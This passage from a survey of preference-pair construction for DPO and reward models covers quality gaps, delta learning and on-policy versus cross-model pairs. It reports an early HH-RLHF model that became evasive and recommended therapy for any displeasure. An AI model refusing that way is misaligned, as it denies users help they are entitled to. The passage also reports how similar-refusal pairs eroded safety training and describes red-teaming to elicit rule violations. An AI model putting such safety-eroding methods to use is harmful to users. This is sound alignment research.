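The curve is steepest at a tie, where a small change in the gap affects the predicted label most. Labels are also noisiest there. At a gap of 0.2, 45% of labels are for the worse response.

However, a developer usually wants to know how much a feature matters in general rather than the exact gap between two particular responses. The last column assumes that the responses differ in a single feature with a weight of 1. The information about that weight is the slope times the square of the feature difference, and it peaks at a gap of 2.4. A near-tie between two almost identical responses therefore provides very little information about the weight.

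The case for near-ties is strongest when the two responses are very different. If one response is frank but curt and the other is kind but evasive, their merits may cancel out. The slope and the feature differences are then both large, so labels on such pairs show how people weigh frankness against kindness.

### Wide gaps in practice

Preference datasets contain many close pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that the AI ratings of the two responses differ by less than 1 point in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs. They divided the dataset into three groups by this difference and used DPO to train a model on 5,000 pairs from each. The group with the largest differences produced the best model, and the group with the smallest produced the worst.

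*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) describes a similar test using pairs whose scores differed by at least 3, exactly 2 or exactly 1. Wider gaps again gave better results. The researchers attribute this pattern to errors by the AI judge. A small error can reverse the label when two scores are close, but rarely when they are far apart.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), however, reports that choosing difficult pairs, where DPO's own scores for the two responses differ only slightly, beat random selection on RewardBench. That benchmark tests how well a model ranks responses rather than how well it writes them.

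### Delta learning

A wide gap in quality can help even when neither response is good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could already write something as good as the better one.

A test of formatting illustrates this. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed lowered the original average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged.

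To build a full preference dataset this way, Geng and colleagues had two small models from the same family answer each prompt. The larger model's answer was always the chosen response, with no labeler involved. They trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on these pairs and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks:

| Training data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
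|---|---|---|
| None (SFT version) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | Several models | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched Tülu 3's own, which used much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge. When GPT-4o labeled the pairs from the two Qwen models, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time.

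OLMo 3's developers used the method with a wider gap, pairing chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Adding pairs judged by an AI model further improved the Instruct version. But *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs from two fixed models did worse than data from many models.

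Geng and colleagues also tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two datasets made the model worse than it had been before DPO. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and the 14B or 32B model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does most harm when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then discourages good behaviour.

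### Does the rejected response matter?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same Tülu 3 model but concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Improving the chosen responses consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones had little effect. This partly agrees with Geng and colleagues' delta learning experiments, where widening the gap beyond 0.55 brought no further benefit. But Geng and colleagues also found that improving the chosen responses added little once they were as good as the model's own.

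Pan and colleagues derive a formula that helps explain how a model can go beyond both responses. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The common setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of chosen responses, 40% of rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's, and nothing else differs. The trained model would then include it in 99.97% of its responses, according to the formula. Real training stops well before this point, but the shift is in the same direction as in the headings test.

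A model trained on pairs like these learns which way to move but not how far. If the chosen response were always slightly franker than the rejected one, the model might become much franker than either. This is an inference from the formula and the headings test, since neither paper measured frankness.

### The sweet spot

The rejected response can also be too bad. A common recipe, similar to LLM-jp-4's, samples several responses from the policy and pairs the one a reward model scores highest with the one it scores lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of responses sampled from 5 to 200, which widened the gap between the best and the worst. The trained models did not improve steadily, and some got worse.

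To find out why, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the rewards for each prompt's 200 responses. They then selected seven responses: the best, the worst, and those closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm s$ and $\mu \pm 2s$. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings and measured the models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

Pairing $\mu+2s$ with $\mu-2s$ gave the best result in most cases. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, it reached 48.18%, about 3 points more than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairing $\mu+2s$ with $\mu+s$ reached only 34.63%. No pairing made a model worse than its starting point.

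Training on best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss, so Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. A model may learn to avoid blatant failures that it rarely produces, and learn little about its usual responses.

Avoiding the extreme probably matters more than hitting exactly two standard deviations. In their practical version of the method, the researchers reject the worst of five random samples. If rewards follow a normal distribution, that response lies on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 lies about 2.7 below it. When the best response was chosen from 400 samples, this method reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best with the worst.

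### A large gap with few incidental differences

The recipe that Xiao and colleagues improved draws both responses from the same policy, so they tend to be fairly similar in style. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure that rewards this kind of similarity. DCRM, short for distance-calibrated reward margin, divides the quality gap by the distance:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_c - r_r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

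Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, and $e$ is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. $p$ is the absolute difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses. A pair scores highly if one response is much better but the two are otherwise alike. This addresses the problem in the mouldy-bathroom example, where a bulleted list got as much credit as a safety warning.

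Huang and Goyal compared three ways of making pairs from UltraFeedback prompts. The next table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates for two of their models:

| Pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Best and worst of five responses from the model itself | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| One response each from Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, labeled by a reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% |
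| The same responses, with Gemma's always chosen | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Pairs of the models' own responses had the highest DCRM, and pairs with Gemma's response always chosen had the lowest. Across all the datasets tested, DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. The correlation is moderate, and the source of the responses also varied between datasets, so it doesn't prove that distance itself makes the results worse. But selecting the pair with the highest DCRM from an existing pool improved results, which makes a causal effect more plausible.

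DCRM poses a risk for values because it relies on the reward model to determine which differences are desirable. If that model gives candour no weight, DCRM counts differences in candour as noise and favours pairs that are equally candid.

### Similar refusals that made a model comply

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the preference displacement that Lambert describes. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen response becomes less likely even though the loss falls, and they showed that the lost probability can go to a response with the opposite meaning.

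The researchers first trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, while "Yes" became much more likely.

This happens because of how a language model represents tokens. The model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each possible next token has a vector, and multiplying it by the hidden state gives the token's logit, which determines its probability. DPO shifts the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, they mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may favour a third token.

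Suppose each vector had only one entry, measuring how negative the token is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Subtracting the entry for "Never" from the entry for "No" gives −1, so training lowers the hidden state. Lowering it by 2 adds 2 to the logit of "Yes", and subtracts 2 from that of "No" and 4 from that of "Never":

| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
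| Yes | 10% | 87% |
| No (chosen) | 80% | 13% |
| Never (rejected) | 10% | 0.2% |

"No" is about 59 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the most likely answer is now "Yes".

Razin and colleagues then tested whether this could undermine safety training. They took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal, and had Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT each write two responses to every request. A judge model identified the refusals, and the researchers always ranked a refusal above an answer that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a general reward model picked the better one.

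The two models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO on these datasets reduced Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

In the simple model with a weighted sum of features, pairs of two refusals would have left the weight on refusal unchanged. In these networks, training only on such pairs made refusal less likely, and so did training only on pairs of two compliant answers.

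### Finding and removing the harmful pairs

For longer responses, the same analysis leads to the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's hidden states across the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected response:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

The first term is large when the model represents the two responses similarly, in which case lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. The second term accounts for how much training on the chosen response raises its own probability. A higher CHES score therefore predicts more displacement.

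Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The higher a group's scores, the further the probability of its chosen responses fell. The number of edits between the two responses did not predict displacement. So DCRM and CHES don't necessarily conflict, although DCRM favours similar pairs and CHES is used to avoid them. For example, adding "not" to a sentence changes little text but may greatly change the model's hidden states.

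In the refusal experiment, the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less.

Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores, so a developer who can recognise refusals might get much of the score's benefit by selecting those pairs directly. The score would be more useful for values that are harder to recognise.

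Later work supports parts of this account but does not support filtering as a general remedy. *Rethinking DPO* reports an experiment in which lost probability did move to responses outside the training data. Kim and colleagues suggest that displacement arises when updates for one pair also affect similar responses in other pairs. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several studies attribute displacement to similar pairs but measure similarity in different ways.

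Pang and colleagues found that CHES filtering on general UltraFeedback data lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 9.4% to 8.1% when they kept 90% of the pairs, and to 6.2% when they kept half. This fits Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where the probability may move to equally good answers. In that case, filtering discards useful data and prevents little harm.

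Pang and colleagues instead ran DPO on the clearer pairs, then SFT on the chosen responses from the closest 10% or so. This raised the win rate to 14.4%, though the model did worse than plain DPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. When they used SFT for about half the pairs, the win rate fell to 3.8%. Other researchers change the loss itself, as in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026).

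### Coarse and fine distinctions

Wide gaps also limit which distinctions a reward model can learn. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies pairs that match the best of $N$ responses with either a random one or the worst. As $N$ grows, the gaps widen and each label becomes more reliable, but comparisons between mid-quality responses become rare.

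In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, reward models trained with $N=2$ were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those trained with $N=8$. With few labels, the larger $N$ did better. On real UltraFeedback prompts, the larger $N$ again did better with few labels, but the smaller $N$ only matched it as labels increased.

Pukdee and colleagues also varied how often low-scoring and high-scoring responses appeared in the pool. For judging safety on PKU-SafeRLHF, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. They recommend keeping plenty of mediocre responses, those between harmful and acceptable, because this widens the learned gap between the two. How different the responses should be therefore depends on the distinction the reward model has to make.

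These experiments measured the benefit of wide gaps for DPO on general benchmarks, the loss of middling comparisons in simulation, and the fall in refusals after training on similar pairs. None of them compared wide and narrow gaps on candour or political stance, so the idea that wide gaps teach coarse distinctions about values and narrow gaps teach finer ones is an inference. Bhatia and colleagues' pairs with opposite stances suggest that two responses can teach a stance when they differ greatly in values but not in quality.

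Teaching some fine distinctions requires the same kind of similar pairs that caused displacement. To teach a model to refuse more kindly, for example, a developer needs labelers to compare two refusals, and a CHES filter would probably discard most of those pairs. Fitting a separate reward model to them, or using SFT on the kinder refusals, might avoid the displacement. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that developers who use DPO should measure how often the model refuses after training, as well as how kindly it does so.

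## Does it matter which models wrote the two responses?

In Huang and Goyal's experiments, models improved most when they wrote both responses in each pair. A pair is on-policy if both responses come from the current version of the model in training. Developers use both on-policy and cross-model pairs, and the better choice seems to depend on whether they want a more capable chatbot or a safer one.

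### How developers build cross-model pairs

UltraFeedback, the source of pairs or prompts for many of the experiments described so far, is a typical cross-model dataset. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and assembled a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 down to Alpaca 7B. For each prompt, they picked four models at random and gave each a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as a reminder to be honest. GPT-4 then rated the four responses together, scoring each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The ratings yield about 340,000 pairs.

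Cui and colleagues wanted varied responses, which a single model rarely provides. A pair from two different models can also include a better answer than the model being trained could write. But better models may have a recognisable style, in which case the labels would favour that style as well as quality. To prevent this, the researchers included models of several sizes from the same family, so that similar writing would appear in both good and bad answers.

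### Own responses or UltraFeedback?

For general chat quality, neither source is always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained models by DPO on either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own, with the same small preference model labeling both. These are the changes in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points:

| Starting model | UltraFeedback's responses | The model's own responses |
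|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT and a round of DPO on UltraFeedback | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Sun and colleagues propose that a weak model first needs varied responses, because it rarely writes a good one itself, and that it later benefits more from high-quality ones. They tested this by training Zephyr on pairs that Llama 3 wrote, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Before any DPO, these pairs helped about as little as Zephyr's own (+5.4). After a round on UltraFeedback, they helped much more than further UltraFeedback pairs (+8.6), though less than Zephyr's own. So variety and quality explain much of the difference, but a model's own responses may have a further advantage.

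They also suggest comparing the model's responses with the dataset's and switching to the model's own once they win more than half the time. Llama 3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which fits the table. The rule failed in one case, when Zephyr won 58% of comparisons after a round of training on its own responses but still improved more with UltraFeedback.

### A larger difference in safety

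Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, ran a similar comparison for safety. They took six pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and fine-tuned each on a mixture of general and safety examples. They then used DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which they built in seven ways:

- **Own responses:** the model wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best and the worst.
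- **Dataset over own:** the response that human labelers had chosen in the original dataset beat the model's own.
- **GPT-4o over own:** GPT-4o's response beat the model's own.
- **Larger over own:** a larger open model's response beat the model's own.
- **Pool of six:** a reward model picked the best and worst responses from the six models in the study.
- **Pool of eleven:** the same, with GPT-4o and four larger models added.
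- **Original pairs:** the dataset's own responses and human labels.

To test the results, the researchers gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public safety benchmark. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows attack success rates in percent, so lower is safer:

| Pairs | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
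|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |
| Pool of eleven | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Original pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Pool of six | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| GPT-4o over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Dataset over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |

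Models trained on their own responses were the safest in all six cases. Some of their leads over the pool of eleven are only two or three requests out of 100 and could be due to chance, but their leads over the three methods that always preferred an outside response are far too large for that. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with prompts from HH-RLHF.

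A second measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, only partly matches GPT-4o's ratings. By this measure, the pool of eleven was safest, with an average attack success rate of 36% compared with 54% for own responses. The methods that always preferred an outside response were still the worst. Searching for phrases can miss refusals with unusual wording, so GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, but the order of the top two is uncertain.

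The researchers tested general ability by applying the same methods to 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. For any one model, average scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, commonsense reasoning and truthfulness differed by at most 2 points between methods. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, all six models scored 4 to 11 points higher when trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses than when trained on pairs of their own responses, which had been best for safety.

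The models given the general tests were trained on different prompts from the models given the safety test. The results don't show how capable the safest models were, or whether they also refused harmless requests.

### Learning who wrote the text

Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses over its own learns to distinguish GPT-4o's writing from its own instead of learning which responses are safe. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, its style predicts every label. The model can then reduce the DPO loss by writing more like GPT-4o, whether or not it refuses harmful requests.

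This could stop a model from learning about safety. Suppose the two responses always differ in style, but only three pairs in ten differ in safety. Once style alone puts the chosen response ahead by 4 in DPO's implicit reward, the factor that scales each update falls from 0.5 to 0.018. Pairs that differ in safety then have little effect too, because the model already predicts their labels correctly from style.

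The training curves fit this account. When the chosen responses always came from GPT-4o, the loss fell to almost zero within the first few steps, but it declined slowly when the model trained on its own responses. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly, but was much less accurate when one model had written both. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was highest where the chosen and rejected responses were easiest to separate. It was lowest where they were moderately easy to separate, perhaps because responses that are very hard to separate hardly differ in safety either.

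The researchers couldn't identify the cue. They tried three corrections to the pairs with the dataset's response as chosen and the model's own as rejected, which had given an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses reduced the rate only to 49%. Removing formatting artefacts raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equally relevant responses gave 53%.

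Training on other models' text doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. Other models wrote both responses in the original pairs, yet training on those pairs led to about half as many successful attacks as always preferring an outside response. A person or a reward model judged the responses in the original pairs and the pools, so the same model's response could be preferred in one comparison and rejected in the next. Cui and colleagues mixed model sizes with this aim.

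Wrong labels could also explain this result. When the outside response always won, nobody checked whether it was safer. If the model had refused a harmful request and the outside model had complied, DPO would have trained the model to comply. Wang and colleagues describe versions in which a reward model labels these pairs, but they don't report the results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the responses from the effect of wrong labels. A more direct test would check whether the trained model's DPO score is higher for an unsafe answer in GPT-4o's style than for a safe one in the model's own style.

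Both explanations raise a concern about pairs like those in OLMo 3's data, where a large model's answer always beats a small one's. There too, which model wrote a response predicts its label every time, and general benchmarks might not reveal a loss of safety. But the model being trained wrote neither response, and Wang and colleagues didn't test that case with fixed labels.

### What on-policy pairs cover

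Oh and colleagues say that collecting pairs from the current policy is meant to reduce off-policy mismatch, the gap between the text in the pairs and what the model now writes. If training makes a model more flattering, new pairs collected from it will contain more flattery, and labelers can object to it. They don't get that chance with pairs collected before training, which don't reflect the change.

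Fresh responses can help even without labels. When Song and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO, its score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench fell from 8.10 to 7.75. When they used HyPO, their hybrid method that also uses unlabeled fresh responses, the score was 8.09.

The drawback is that labelers can only judge responses the model writes. If a share $q$ of its responses are frank and it writes two independently, the chance that exactly one is frank is $2q(1-q)$. For 10,000 prompts, that gives 5,000 contrasting pairs when 50% of responses are frank, 198 when 1% are, and about 20 when 0.1% are. A model that is never frank produces none, however many rounds of training it goes through.

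The same arithmetic could explain an apparent conflict between two safety results. Razin and colleagues found that DPO on a model's own responses made it refuse less, whereas Wang and colleagues got their safest models that way. The models Razin and colleagues used already refused most of the requests, so most of the pairs contained two refusals. Those Wang and colleagues used had only been through SFT, and choosing the best and worst of several responses made a pair more likely to contain one safe and one unsafe answer.

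### Sampling on both sides of the policy

A developer can widen the contrast without bringing in another model. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the flattening of the logistic curve at wide quality gaps. DPO corrects a small error in its estimate of a gap $z$ in proportion to the curve's slope, so if all pairs are equally common, it corrects wide gaps more slowly than narrow ones. To even this out, pairs should appear in proportion to the inverse of the slope:

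$$\frac{1}{\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$$

The 2 corresponds to ordinary pairs, with both responses drawn at random. The other two terms correspond to pairs with one response drawn in proportion to $e^{r}$, which favours high scores, and the other in proportion to $e^{-r}$, which favours low ones. The true scores are unknown, so the practical version replaces them with the policy's own DPO scores.

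In a simplified setting with a fixed list of responses and no noise, Shi and colleagues prove that the largest error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$ with ordinary pairs and $0.611^{2^T-1}$ with the practical mixture. After five steps, these limits are 0.07 and 0.0000002. They also prove that ordinary pairs can't match the faster rate in general.

*PILAF*, by Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), reaches a similar rule by a different argument. The DPO loss measures how well a policy predicts labels, but the developer wants a policy that has high true scores and stays near the reference model. Feng and colleagues prove that, with the right pairs, reducing the loss moves the policy in almost the same direction as directly improving the developer's objective would.

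For some of the pairs, both methods draw one response from each of two altered policies:

$$\pi^{\pm}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\pm a}$$

The version with the plus sign exaggerates what training has changed, and the one with the minus sign partly undoes it. Shi and colleagues set $a$ to 0.5. PILAF sets it to $\beta$, which was 0.1 in the experiments, and uses the altered policies for half of its pairs. Suppose training has raised the share of frank responses from 10% to 30%. With $a$ at 0.5, the plus version would be frank about 46% of the time and the minus version about 18%. With $a$ at 0.1, the shares would be about 33% and 27%. If training hasn't changed how often the model is frank, neither method makes frank responses noticeably more common.

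Shi and colleagues tested their method on prompts from the Safe-RLHF dataset, with a reward model as the labeler. After three rounds, the same reward model compared the trained models' answers to new prompts with those of the starting model:

| Source of the two responses | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Both from the starting model | 73.3% |
| Both from the current model | 78.3% |
| One from each | 78.7% |
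| Shi and colleagues' mixture | 80.7% |

Most of the gain came from using the current model's responses, and the new mixture added 2.4 points. On a more general set of prompts, the mixture beat ordinary on-policy pairs by only 0.9 points, which is within the variation between runs.

Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF prompts, also using a reward model as the labeler. When they collected pairs in large batches, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. It ended with an average reward of −9.80 and a KL divergence of 25.0 from the reference model, compared with −10.16 and 35.2 for ordinary on-policy pairs. When they collected new pairs at every step, the final rewards were almost equal (−4.88 and −4.96), but PILAF again stayed closer to the reference model. PILAF needs about 50% more computation to generate each pair but no extra labels.

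Both experiments used safety-related prompts, but neither measured how often the trained models complied with harmful requests. The reward model was both labeler and judge, so the results show that these pairs are an efficient way to learn the reward model's preferences, whatever those are.

### Using disagreement between models to find distinctions

Models from different companies can also help a developer find which comparisons are worth collecting. On everyday requests, 21 leading models expressed broadly similar values, but requests that force a choice between two values can bring out differences. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated a large number of such requests to find gaps in model specs, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave.

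They began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had three models write user requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Other versions of each request leaned towards one of the values. After filtering, more than 300,000 distinct scenarios remained.

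Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each scenario. Claude 4 Opus scored every response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values, and the researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

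Disagreement between models often pointed to problems in the written rules. The researchers had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published spec. All five models failed this check in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. In some of these cases two principles conflicted, for example when refusing a request might break the rule to assume good intentions but answering it might break a safety rule. The judges agreed on only about 70% of answers, often because they interpreted the same principle differently.

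In other scenarios, the models gave very different answers that all complied with the spec. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others didn't, but the spec didn't favor either kind of refusal. Labelers could choose between them if they saw both in one pair.

This resembles active learning with an unusually varied ensemble, but disagreement can't reveal a leaning that all the models share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this breaks the spec's rule to present views from across the spectrum, though another of its principles calls for factual accuracy. The models that wrote the scenarios also refused to write about many high-risk topics, so few scenarios involve serious biological or chemical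 dangers.

The study identifies distinctions that a spec leaves open, but the researchers didn't collect human preferences on them or train a model on the answers. Pairing the existing answers is an obvious next step, but it could recreate the authorship problem. For instance, Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often, while OpenAI's models more often emphasised efficiency. Labelers who usually preferred one of these values would usually also be choosing the same company's writing style. A developer could avoid this by having one model write both answers, as Bhatia and colleagues did for their pairs with opposite stances.

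## What do pairs from adversarial prompts teach?

Requests that force two values to conflict can bring out differences between models, and adversarial prompts can bring out failures. If one response in a pair fails and the other doesn't, a model can learn from the label to avoid that failure.

### Choosing the worse response

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and saw two responses at every turn. In helpfulness conversations, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the better response. In red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke harmful or toxic replies and picked the more harmful one, but for training, the less harmful response counted as the better one. In both kinds of conversation,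 the chat continued from the response they had picked.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The first model, before any preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several samples (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained on the earlier comparisons, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

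Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were very helpful and much less harmful than models trained for helpfulness alone. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did significantly worse than chance on the other. This is probably because a reward model that has only learned helpfulness gives higher scores to responses that do what the user asks, and in red-teaming conversations those are often the harmful ones.

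But at an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained models had become evasive and gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think training had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model only has to recognise harmful requests and decline to answer them to get a very good harmlessness score. Another of their experiments suggests that recognising harmful requests is easy. After seeing just ten harmful prompts, a simple detector that used a model's internal activations ranked a harmful prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one 94% of the time.

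A better reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it, which the researchers call "hostage negotiation". They believe their models couldn't learn this because labelers were told to pick the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid and gave no guidance about the best replies.

That instruction affected which pairs came next, because once a worker had picked a harmful reply, every later pair continued a conversation that already contained it. It can't have removed information from any single pair, since identifying the worse of two responses also identifies the better one. The source of the responses probably mattered as well. About 95% of the red-teaming comparisons came from the first model and none from the most recent ones, so labelers may seldom have seen a skilful refusal next to a blunt one.

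Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They recommend that others let workers pick the better response, but in early trials some workers found it confusing to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful reply, and they made labeling errors.

### Probing one rule at a time

Red-teamers who are free to look for any kind of harm tend to overlook some kinds. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). They showed each participant one rule, asked them to get Sparrow to break it, and then asked whether it had.

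These conversations produced labels for broken rules, not preference pairs. The researchers used the labels to train one model to predict violations, and trained others to predict people's choices among ordinary responses. They then used scores from both kinds of model in reinforcement learning. Participants got the finished chatbot to break the rule in only 8% of conversations.

To test whether specific rules helped people find violations, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot. Half the participants tried to make it break a specific rule, and the other half looked for harm in general. People with a specific rule were more likely to elicit a violation of it. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which the general group rarely thought of even though their instructions listed it.

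Specific rules also made the labels more reliable. Agreement between raters was 0.53 when they judged violations of specific rules and 0.37 when they judged harm in general, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But at least 19 of the general conversations contained harms that no rule covered, so a developer who only probes listed rules would miss some problems.

Sparrow did not improve on every rule, and it remained vulnerable on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice, among others. The researchers think this is partly because they collected less data on these rules to protect participants' well-being. Protecting labelers can therefore leave gaps in the training data where failures are most unpleasant to read.

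### Looking where the score is highest

People can only probe for failures they can imagine. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead used the reward model to generate the cases a person should label. Their method, ReQueST, builds a hypothetical behaviour $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the behaviour's probability under a model of the environment, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. The method uses four versions of $J$, which look for the behaviours with the most disagreement among an ensemble of reward models, the highest predicted reward, the lowest predicted reward, and the greatest distance from anything labeled so far.

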